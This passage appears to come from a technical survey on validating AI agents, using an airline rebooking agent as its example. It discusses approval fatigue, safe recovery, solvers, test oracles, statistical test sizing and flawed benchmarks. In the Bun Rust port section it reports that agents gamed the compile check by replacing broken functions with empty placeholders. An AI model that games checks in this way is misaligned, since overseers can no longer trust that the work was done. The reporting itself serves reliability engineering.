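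### What human approval adds

Human approval can catch errors that no rule describes, but only if people read the requests. Suppose the airline's staff review 1,000 refund requests a day, and 20 of them are wrong. If careful reading catches 90% of the errors, two wrong refunds go out each day. If staff approve half the requests without reading them, 11 go out. This habit, known as approval fatigue, is more likely when almost every request is correct, so it could get worse as the agent improves.

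None of these guardrail studies measured how often staff approve erroneous requests. *SABER* and *LEANGUARD* used models in place of people, and in the AgentSpec test the researchers inspected the flagged programs. Ge and colleagues' survey found that controlled evaluations of agents are common but evidence from sustained use is more limited. The rate is therefore uncertain, and the airline would have to measure it, for example by mixing known errors into the requests and counting how many its staff reject.

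Whether a person catches an error also depends on what the request shows. "Refund €60?" gives a member of staff little to check, whereas "€220 − €160 − €0 fee = €60" shows that no fee was deducted. The person also needs a reason to object. A passenger can tell whether she wants the Saturday flight, but she has no reason to query a refund that is €25 too high. Authority tiers, which reserve some decisions for staff, can send each question to the right person and reduce the number of requests.

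An approval should cover only what the person saw. In SABER, the agent's next action after user feedback runs without another confirmation. If the passenger rejects one flight and the agent chooses another, the second choice could take effect without the passenger seeing it. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the state of the data and the details on the screen, and let the agent use it only once. If the Saturday fare rises from €160 to €190 after the passenger agrees, the agent has to ask again.

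### Recovering without paying twice

When a run fails partway through, the harness can start again from a checkpoint. The checkpoint doesn't include the outside world, which is how a restored agent can pay the same refund twice:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint after step 7.
2. The agent requests the €35 refund, and the payment service pays it.
3. The harness crashes before it records the payment.
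4. It restarts from the checkpoint, in which the refund is still outstanding.
5. The model writes a new request, and the payment service pays again.

An idempotency key won't prevent the second payment if the key changes with the model's wording. The harness should therefore create the key itself from facts that can't vary between attempts, such as the booking-change number and the word "refund". The key should leave out the amount, because if the restored agent calculated €60 instead of €35, the second refund would look new.

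Durable execution, a technique from conventional software, removes much of the need to repeat steps. The harness logs each step's result when the step finishes. After a crash, it runs the program again but takes the results of finished steps from the log. For an agent, the log must include the model's outputs as well as the tools' results, since the model might produce different outputs the second time. If the crash comes after a payment but before its log entry, the second run may still repeat the payment.

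Sankar and colleagues close that gap by recording a reservation before the agent makes the call. Once the reservation exists, the agent can't repeat a single-use action, even if nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. The passenger can't receive two refunds, but she may receive none if the crash came before the request reached the payment service. A person or program still has to check the payment service's records to find out whether the refund was issued.

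Once a wrong action has taken effect, it can only be offset by a new one, called a compensating action. The airline can move a passenger back to her Friday flight if the seat is still free. It can ask her to return €25, but she may refuse. Because compensation can fail, developers should put the actions that are hardest to reverse last, as the airline does with the refund.

None of these mechanisms corrects a faulty plan, so restoring a checkpoint would probably have been enough on its own in only a minority of Wang and colleagues' failed runs. If the airline agent noted a €0 fee from last year's page in step 3, a checkpoint saved after that step still contains the note, and restoring an earlier one sends the agent back to the same page. The harness has to change something before the second attempt, for example by fetching the fee from another source or handing the case to staff.

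The harness also has to identify which later results relied on the wrong fee. If the agent's notes record where each fact came from, the harness can discard the price difference along with the fee but keep the flight search. Wang and colleagues judged such records to be the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than for any other control. Most of those 20 runs had begun with an invented fact, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected.

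## When should a deterministic solver do the reasoning?

Checks and guardrails are meant to catch mistakes in the model's reasoning. A developer can instead give part of the reasoning to a deterministic solver, a program such as a constraint solver, planner or proof checker that gives the same answer to the same formal input. The solver applies every fare rule it receives, but somebody must first write the rule in a formal language. If a language model does this, it may make mistakes in the translation instead of the reasoning.

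Developers combine models and solvers in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What ordinary software does | How a wrong result gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and solve | Turns the request into formal constraints | A solver finds an answer that meets them | The constraints don't match what people meant |
| Propose and check | Suggests complete answers | A checker accepts or rejects each one | The checker lacks a rule |
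| Fixed program with narrow calls | Makes one small choice at a time | A program sets the order of steps and the permitted choices | The model picks a permitted option that doesn't suit the user |

The gates described earlier apply propose and check to a single step, whereas the systems below mostly apply it to a whole plan.

### Rebooking as a constraint problem

Suppose the airline's passenger holds a €220 Standard ticket for Friday evening and wants to leave before noon on Saturday. The search returns five Saturday flights.

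| Flight | Departure | Ticket type | Price | Free seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 07:10 | Basic | €130 | 6 |
| B | 08:30 | Standard | €150 | 0 |
| C | 09:40 | Standard | €160 | 2 |
| D | 11:20 | Standard | €185 | 9 |
| E | 15:30 | Standard | €140 | 4 |

The airline exchanges Standard tickets only for Standard or Flexible ones, and it charges €25 unless it moved the original flight. The problem has three variables: the new flight x, the fee f and the refund r. The constraints are

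- departure(x) is before 12:00
- seats(x) ≥ 1
- type(x) is Standard or Flexible
- f = 0 if the airline moved the original flight, and 25 otherwise
- r = 220 − price(x) − f

The objective is to maximize r. Only flights C and D meet every constraint, with refunds of €35 and €10, so the solver returns C.

Suppose a model writes these constraints and gets the third one wrong. It applies the condition to the ticket the passenger holds instead of the ticket she would receive. Her old ticket is Standard, so the condition excludes no flights. The solver returns flight A with a refund of €65, and it can correctly prove that no flight meeting the written constraints gives a larger refund. But the passenger ends up with a Basic ticket that the airline's rules don't allow. Running the solver again gives the same answer, and a checker that uses the same constraints accepts it.

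A sound solver returns only answers that satisfy the constraints it received. A complete solver finds an answer if one exists and otherwise proves that none does, given enough time. Some solvers can also prove that an answer is the best possible. These guarantees don't cover whether the constraints match the airline's rules, whether the prices are current, or whether the booking system will accept the change. Even with a deterministic solver, the same message can produce different answers on different days, because a model may translate it into different constraints.

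A proof that no answer exists can be useful too. If the passenger also insists on a refund of at least €50, the solver can report that the departure before noon, the ticket type and the refund cannot all be met together. The agent can then tell her that the 15:30 flight would get her a €55 refund.

A short program could try each of five flights. A solver is more useful when choices affect each other. If the airline cancels a flight with 180 passengers and has 12 later flights, there are 12¹⁸⁰ ways to assign the passengers, and each seat it gives to one is no longer free for another.

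### Travel plans with and without a solver

The best-known test of translate and solve uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for multi-day US trips. A plan names the cities, transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day, and passes only if it meets every constraint. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

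The model lists the steps for setting up the problem in plain language, then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights and hotels and adds constraints. Z3 searches for a plan. If none exists, it returns the conflicting constraints so that the model can suggest a change. The prompts contain three worked examples. The table shows the results on 1,000 test requests.

| Method | Delivered a plan | Plan passed | Delivered plans that were wrong |
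|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search tools | 93.1% | 0.6% | 99% |
| GPT-4 given all the information | 100% | 4.4% | 96% |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 69.9% | 67.8% | 3% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 95.4% | 93.9% | 2% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, passed 10% of a smaller set of 180 requests without a solver. All these models are now old, but the last column is still informative. Z3 can't return a plan that breaks the constraints it is given, so the wrong plans must come from errors in the constraints, the data or the conversion of Z3's answer back into a plan. With a solver, most failures were visible because the traveller received no plan. Only 1.3% of all requests failed because Z3 reached its 30-minute limit.

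Silent errors were more common on unfamiliar problems. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four new kinds of task, with a travel example and only a few lines of description. On a warehouse task with 25 scenarios, the system delivered 21 answers, of which 18 were optimal and three were wrong. Rewording the prompts on the original travel task lowered GPT-4's pass rate from 93.3% to 86.7%. The researchers describe the system as robust to rewording, but a drop of that size would matter to an airline.

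Systems can also score well on TravelPlanner without a solver. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a GPT-4o system that retrieves information, plans, and refines the plan up to eight times. It passed 91.1% of the 180 requests. This is close to Z3's 93.3% on the same set in the main comparison, with either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. When the model first put each request into a fixed format, the best Z3 system reached 98.9%. Its pass rate on the hardest requests was 80%.

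Newer models also do far better than GPT-4 did, though trip planning is still difficult. *TREK* (2026) tested 15 agents on complex trips. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. TREK's tasks differ from TravelPlanner's, so comparing its 46% with the 94% on TravelPlanner doesn't show how much a solver would help.

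Whether a solver would help depends on the type of failure. The best agent did worst on travellers' implicit needs, satisfying them on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them. Its next-highest failure rate was 13.3%, on checks of whether a traveller could get between places on the same day. The worst agent failed 93.8% of those checks. A solver could rule out impossible journeys if it had the travel times, but it can't satisfy an unstated need until somebody recognises the need and writes it as a constraint.

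### When the model proposes and a checker decides

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that using a model only as a translator wastes much of its knowledge. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model suggests whole plans and a set of critics tests them:

1. The model proposes a plan and converts it into the format each critic needs.
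2. Hard critics check correctness, such as timing, resources and whether each action is possible when its turn comes. They are programs.
3. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and may be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The system returns only plans that pass its hard critics, so it is as sound as those critics. Its chance of finding a plan depends on the model. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being valid, the system finds a valid plan within 15 rounds 79% of the time, by the same calculation as pass@k. More rounds don't help if the model never proposes a valid plan.

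In tests with VAL, a program that checks formal plans, this loop raised success to 82% on block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds, and to 70% on logistics tasks. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking tasks with misleading names, success reached only about 10%, because the models rarely generated anything useful.

Kambhampati and colleagues also report that the success rate on TravelPlanner rose sixfold from 0.7% with up to ten rounds of feedback. This doesn't show that the model learned from the feedback, because ten independent attempts would produce a larger gain, to about 7%, if every task were equally hard. The choice of model matters more. Hao and colleagues cite pass rates for LLM-Modulo of 20% with GPT-4 Turbo and 65% with o1-preview.

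Propose and check has a practical advantage when rules come from different places. The airline could add a critic for a new baggage rule without changing the others, and a critic doesn't have to search for an answer. But people still have to approve the critics' rules. Kambhampati and colleagues assign this to a domain expert, who works with a model to write the rules once for each domain. In the rebooking example, a critic that applied the ticket-type condition to the wrong ticket would accept flight A, just as the solver did.

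### Who checks the rules?

Three systems from 2026 give different answers to this question.

| System | Who writes the formal rules | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Railway data checks | A model drafts them once | Engineers, before anyone relies on them |
| EngiAgent | A model writes them anew for each problem | Another model call, during the run |
| Requirements reuse | They come with an existing catalogue | No independent review reported |

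The railway system comes from CLEARSY, a French engineering company. Modern European trains rely on data from the track, including speed limits and the positions of balises, which are devices on the track that send messages to passing trains. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the system checks this data against formal rules. Claude drafts the rules in B, a mathematical language consisting of set theory, logic and arithmetic. A conventional program converts the track database, and a solver then tests each rule and reports any counterexample.

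One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the rule must use the value 500. Some early drafts of distance rules used unscaled numbers, and a value of 5 would have required a gap of only five centimetres.

The researchers catalogued 147 rules from the official specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data, because the others depend on things such as the train's behaviour or how messages are encoded. The team has formalised 22 of the 43, or 15% of the catalogue, and has written another 60 rules for engineering practice and data consistency.

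In a test of 42 rules on a database with deliberate errors, 28 rules passed, seven failed and seven had nothing to check. Each failure matched one of the deliberate errors. Reporting "nothing to check" separately prevents the common mistake of counting untested rules as passes. An airline rule about unaccompanied children, for example, hasn't been tested if no child appears in the bookings. The team has so far run three rules on the first realistic database, and all three passed.

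Lecomte and Germain list eight kinds of material for human review, each with a reviewer, a reference and grounds for rejection. For example, a signalling engineer and a specialist in B check whether each rule matches its clause in the specification. CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review its rules. The results of the new review aren't out yet, so we don't know how often Claude's drafts were wrong. In the paper's main example of a caught error, the simulator rejected a scenario Claude had written because it lacked the required digital fingerprints, but this doesn't show that the system would catch dangerous track data.

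*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tackles problems that have no fixed set of rules, such as scheduling a community's electricity storage. It uses five agents: one extracts the data and constraints, one writes a mathematical model, one verifies the model, one runs a solver, and one evaluates the result. A coordinator sends each error to the agent best placed to fix it. The researchers tested the system on 53 problems from published papers and counted a solution as feasible only if it met every mandatory constraint. They checked this by running code, and human experts then confirmed the results.

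| Language model | Best earlier system | EngiAgent, fixed order | EngiAgent with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.55% | 47.17% | 64.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.77% | 39.62% | 50.94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.30% | 67.92% | 75.47% |

The earlier systems were built for research, data science or mathematical modelling, so the comparison favours EngiAgent. With GPT-4o, a data-science agent called DS-Agent produced numerical answers for 33 problems, but only three were feasible. The others often failed because DS-Agent had changed the data or ignored constraints. EngiAgent produced numerical answers for 35 problems, and 34 were feasible. A solver alone wouldn't have prevented DS-Agent's errors, since a solver can correctly solve a problem that has been altered.

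In EngiAgent, a language model compares the mathematical model with the original problem. This check helps, since removing it greatly reduced the share of feasible solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the two match. Zhou and colleagues also found that language models scoring written solutions often gave high marks to infeasible ones. The main measure doesn't test whether a solution is optimal, so a feasible schedule may still be costly.

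*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a system that chooses software requirements from a catalogue in which some items are mandatory, some are optional, and some exclude each other. A fixed program moves through the catalogue one decision at a time. At each decision, a model with 8 billion parameters proposes items, and a Python function rejects any combination that breaks the catalogue's rules.

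All ten test projects ended with a valid set of requirements. The function had to correct only one violation, in a project whose description asked for a "cheap and lightweight" system. Ibrahim reports that early versions without the function often broke the rules. But if the function rejected only one proposal, something else must also have improved, and no experiment has yet separated the effect of that improvement from the effect of the function.

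"Hallucination-free" in the paper's title means only that the system's choices obey the catalogue. For one small business, the system selected every requirement in Ibrahim's reference answer, but 69% of its selections weren't in that answer. Ibrahim wrote the reference himself and points out that several answers can be legitimate, but a small business could still receive a valid specification for far more software than it needs.

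### Tests and proofs as oracles for long runs

An oracle is a trusted procedure that decides whether an output is correct. It is especially useful on long runs because the agent can keep working until the oracle accepts the result. In the three-state model of recovery, an oracle raises the chance of repair only for errors it can detect, and repeating the loop doesn't change that.

A test suite checks a program only on chosen inputs, whereas a proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, and an accepted proof covers every case the theorem describes. Kambhampati and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry as an example of a long search that depends on such a checker, in which a model suggests steps for geometry problems and symbolic software checks them. A proof can still establish the wrong statement or, as with LEANGUARD, cover only the rules that someone wrote down.

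The port of Bun to Rust is a much larger example of agents working against an oracle. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner's account isn't independent. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

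The work took place in stages:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files.
2. Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage at about two days, after which nothing compiled.
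3. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents.
4. The agents worked through failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

The test suite fit the job unusually well. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Debian Linux it contains 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

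Agents can satisfy an oracle without doing the work. When the goal was to make the code compile, some replaced the broken functions with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this, and before merging the code he checked that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

An oracle can also reject a correct result. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

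### What Bun's tests could not show

After the suite passed, users and developers found 19 regressions, all of which Sumner says are fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He explains four of them.

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removes a debugging check from released versions, and the check contained a necessary action | Live updates failed in some web projects, although debug versions worked |
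| The agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and Bun crashed on some real projects |
| A Rust function doesn't accept text data with an odd number of bytes | Bun crashed where it had previously ignored the last byte |
| Rust processed colour markers after inserting package names, not before | A stray letter appeared after some names |

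The suite covered only the situations people had thought to test. The old version had the same suite, yet its last Zig release still had 128 bugs that the new version fixes. People have noticed 19 regressions so far, or one per 28,000 lines translated, but this count leaves out any they haven't noticed. After the merge, the team added fuzzing, which runs Bun on huge numbers of generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 more fixes.

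Sumner reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June with little sign of trouble. Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port is in use.

Translation suits this method better than most agent tasks because the old program supplies both the specification and the expected results. If the airline moved its fare rules to a new system, it could similarly replay old bookings and compare the refunds. This would catch changes in behaviour but also preserve the old system's mistakes.

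### When a model plans as well as a planner

Kambhampati and colleagues based their design on the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, but that claim is largely outdated for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks written in a formal language. They compared the models with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and gave each planner 30 minutes per task.

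| System | Tasks solved | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that developers no longer need a planner to make up for models being unable to plan. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. But Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the invalid ones, so the result supports having a model propose plans and a validator check them as much as it supports the model itself. Without VAL, a user couldn't have reliably told Gemini's 245 valid plans from any invalid ones it produced for the other tasks.

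Gemini and the planner Scorpion Maidu also did well on different kinds of task. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on 45 planetary rover tasks Gemini solved only 16 and the planner 31. Running both on every task and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 279 of them. Planners often need only seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. The tests accepted any valid plan, so they don't show that models can find the best one, a problem on which Corrêa and colleagues consider classical planners far ahead.

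Better models therefore weaken the case for hand-built planning more than the case for independent checking. They also translate more accurately, which helps a system that uses a solver.

### Choosing for a given task

A solver needs rules that somebody can write down and take responsibility for. CLEARSY could test only 43 of its 147 rules against the data it had, so a developer should state which rules the solver covers and what handles the rest.

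The developer should then compare silent errors with and without the solver. Suppose a current model makes a wrong single-flight change in 0.5% of requests. If it translated each request into constraints for a solver and made a silent mistake 1.5% of the time, roughly the rate for Claude 3 Opus on TravelPlanner, wrong bookings would triple. GPT-4 got over 95% of trips wrong without a solver, so for it the same translation error rate was a large improvement. The airline can estimate its own rate by testing the system on requests whose answers it knows. These should include tempting wrong answers, such as a cheaper Basic ticket.

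The airline can avoid most translation at runtime by writing its fare rules once and having staff review them. The model then extracts only the passenger's wishes, such as "Saturday before noon", and the agent reads them back to her. A mistake in a reviewed rule affects every passenger it covers, but staff can correct it in one place.

The cost of an error determines how much of this work is worthwhile. For the airline, a reasonable division would be:

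| Task | Who or what decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a refund | A short program | The formula is fixed and mistakes cost money |
| Choosing one replacement flight | The model proposes, and a program checks the fare rules | There are few options and checking is cheap |
| Rebooking 180 passengers after a cancellation | A solver | The choices compete for the same seats |
| Waiving a fee after a bereavement | A member of staff | The decision needs judgement that no rule captures |
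| Interpreting "I have to be there for the wedding" | The model, which asks what time it starts | No solver can use a deadline that nobody has stated |

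## How much testing would show that an agent is fit for use?

Suppose the airline wants evidence that its agent handles at least 99% of requests correctly. An agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n independent runs in a row. Once n is large enough to push that chance below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the agent does better than 99%, because a worse agent would rarely achieve one. For a required reliability R, setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

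n = ln 0.05 / ln R

| Required reliability | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a quick estimate of n is three divided by the failure rate the airline will tolerate.

This is called 95% confidence. It means that an agent below the required reliability would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. The figure also applies to only one attempt at the test. If a team changes its agent after each failed test and tries again, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of five versions, each just below 95% reliability, will succeed in all 59 runs.

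A strict test can also reject good agents. An agent with 99.9% reliability, which fails a tenth as often as the airline's requirement allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. If the airline instead allows at most one failure in 473 runs, the chance of rejecting this agent falls to 8%. The airline has to choose between the two tests before it sees any results.

### What the calculation assumes

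The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the test requests are a random sample of real ones, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the agent doesn't change afterwards. Tests of agents often break all four assumptions.

Running one request 299 times shows how the agent handles that request but very little about how it handles others. Testing many similar requests has the same limitation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks written from 47 templates, and it uses the template as the unit for its statistics because tasks from one template share the same mechanism. If an agent passed all 201 tasks, counting them as independent would support a claim of 98.5% reliability, while counting only the templates would support 94%.

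Test requests written by staff also differ from real ones. Suppose 2% of passengers ask to change a booking for a flight that another airline operates, but the tests include no such request. An agent that always gets these requests wrong could pass every test, even though its true reliability is at most 98%.

Graders miss errors and also reject correct work, especially when they are language models. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models judging the individual steps of a run overlook small factual errors and policy breaches in long texts. They also mark correct steps as wrong because of constraints they have imagined.

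Finally, the result applies only to the tested system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats test evidence as expiring when the model, the data it retrieves or its tools change. Some of these changes come from outside the airline, such as when a provider retires a model.

### The limits of testing alone

Some industries need far higher reliability than 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that this target is met would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

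Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody could run tests long enough to demonstrate the low failure rates required of life-critical software. They argued that running several separately written programs together doesn't solve the problem, because calculating their combined reliability would require the programs to fail independently, and showing that they do would need just as much testing.

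Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how likely a system with no test failures is to keep succeeding. Suppose that before testing, every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next m runs also succeed is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). An agent that has passed 299 runs therefore has only about a 50% chance (300/599) of passing another 299. A more confident prediction must rely on more than the test record.

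Time is less of an obstacle for the airline, which can run thousands of simulated bookings at once. The grader's errors become the obstacle instead. A claim of 99.99% reliability needs 29,956 runs without a failure. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct run in 1,000, even a perfect agent would appear to fail about 30 times, and people would have to investigate each apparent failure.

Evidence about the design can support claims that testing can't. Suppose the agent passes 299 runs, which lets the airline claim that at most 1% of requests go wrong. If the payment service refuses any automatic refund above €100, the average overpayment is at most €1 per request. Without the cap, the test doesn't limit the average overpayment. A mistaken refund of €20,000 in one request out of 10,000 would cost €2 per request on average, and 299 runs would miss it 97% of the time.

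The cap is a few lines of code, so testers can check it much more thoroughly than they can test the agent. The argument depends on the agent having no other way to pay. A second model that checks refunds would add weaker support than the cap, because models often make the same errors. Pan, Hong and Xie warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that their failures are independent.

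### When the answer key is wrong

Many developers rely on public benchmarks, some of which contain a surprising number of errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Some of the excluded tasks refer to past dates, which made the requested action impossible, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the other 26. This count comes from an audit in *SABER*, which estimates that errors limited airline scores to about 70% and retail scores to about 92%.

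An agent can still pass a faulty task. The most accurate agent in Princeton's results scored 58.8% on the full set, more than the 52% it would have scored by passing all 26 sound tasks and failing every faulty one.

Two audits of software benchmarks by OpenAI found similar problems.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 problems | 731 public tasks |
| What reviewers examined | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged |
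| What they found | 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws | 200 broken tasks in a review assisted by agents, 249 in a review by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | About 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't include that name, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some original repairs, which suggests that those repairs were in their training data. A model that reproduces the name `get_annotation` from training passes the faulty test, so the benchmark can rank it above an equally good model that doesn't.

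OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after the second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes faults including tests that are too strict and tests that let incomplete work pass. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3, so at least ten points came from broken tasks.

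The SWE-bench Verified audit probably missed most lenient tests, because it examined only problems that a model often failed. An airline that investigates only its agent's failures would miss lenient tests for the same reason.

To see how grading errors distort an estimate, let f be the chance that the grader rejects a correct run and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An agent with true reliability R then appears to have a reliability of

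R(1 − f) + (1 − R)a

With f at 30% and a at 20%, the results are:

| True reliability | Measured reliability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 67.5% |
| 99% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 70% |

Raising the agent's actual success rate from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of its failures but raises the measured score by only 4.5 points. Repeating the runs only makes the airline more confident in the wrong number, because a wrong answer key causes the same grading errors every time. Wrong keys can also make a good agent look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration improved once they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, since agents no longer lost credit for confidently giving the right answer.

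Small grading errors matter just as much in a test that allows no failures. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct runs, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 runs. If the grader instead accepts half of the incorrect runs, the airline needs 598 runs to support the same claim.

### A validation plan for the airline agent

The airline needs both a scenario suite, to check for faults where the designers expect them, and a random sample of past requests, to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. A score on the scenario suite isn't an estimate of reliability, because difficult cases are much more common in the suite than in real life.

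Before testing the agent, the airline should test the graders. A correct reference run should pass, a run with a planted error should fail, and grading the same run again should give the same verdict. Even the reference run needs checking. *Veritas* (2026), a system for building graders, found that the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks in its test environment. A run that changes nothing should usually fail too, unless the correct response is to refuse. *Veritas* also found that the reference solution changes nothing in the database in 24 of the airline tasks in τ²-bench. For these tasks, the grader has to examine the agent's reply, or an agent that did nothing would pass.

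**Scenarios.** Each rule in the airline's contract should have several scenarios. Song derives ordinary, boundary, failure and adversarial ones. For the rule against refunds before the booking system confirms a change, they might be:

| Type | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The booking system confirms the change at once | Refund €35 |
| Boundary | Confirmation arrives just before the five-minute limit | Wait, then refund €35 |
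| Failure | The system receives the request but its reply gets lost | Pay nothing and report the outcome as unknown |
| Adversarial | The passenger claims that staff have already confirmed the change | Check the booking record before paying |

The suite has 48 scenarios, four for each of 12 rules. Running each scenario five times in its original wording and five times in each of five paraphrases takes 1,440 runs. A person should check the paraphrases, because rewording can change the request, for example by turning "Saturday morning" into "this weekend".

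Song would release an agent only if it passes every repeat of every safety scenario and scores at least 95% on measures of quality. Checking each scenario separately is sensible, but ten successes in ten runs of a scenario support a claim of only 74% reliability on it. Rules that the agent must never break therefore also need a gate.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into calls with a 20% probability. At that rate, 83% of eight-call runs would contain at least one fault, far more than in normal service. The airline should also inject specific faults, such as a crash just after a payment, because random ones may never occur at the most dangerous moment. It should report the results of these tests separately from ordinary reliability.

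To score a whole run, the grader should compare the entire database and all outgoing messages with what the request authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a trap in which an agent asked to move a meeting also sends unrequested invitations to people outside the company. A grader that checked only the meeting's new time would miss this. Scoring individual steps shows how the agent reached its result. In a refund task, for example, it shows whether the agent read the current fare rules and got the passenger's consent, or reached the right refund by luck. Programs should check these steps where possible, because model judges make mistakes.

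**Staged release.** The thresholds here are invented, but the airline should fix its own before it starts.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handle a random sample of past requests in a copy of the booking system | No failures in 299 requests |
| Shadow | Propose actions on live requests while staff do the work | Staff can explain every difference from their own decisions |
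| Approval | Act once staff approve each change and refund | At most one wrong proposal in 473 requests |
| Limited release | Act alone on 5% of requests | No wrong refunds in 2,995 audited requests |

Replay is the least realistic stage, because a simulated passenger has to answer questions the real passenger was never asked. The approval stage tests live conversations, but its error count is accurate only if staff read the proposals. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend limiting early use to tasks that require human confirmation.

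When monitoring the agent, the airline should record how many requests it handles as well as how many go wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie illustrate this with tests of self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times higher.

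Failures can also come in bursts, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the evidence for a decline disappeared once Pan, Hong and Xie allowed for the extra variation. If an outdated fare page causes 20 wrong refunds in one afternoon, the airline shouldn't count them as 20 independent events or take a quiet week afterwards as proof that the problem has been fixed.

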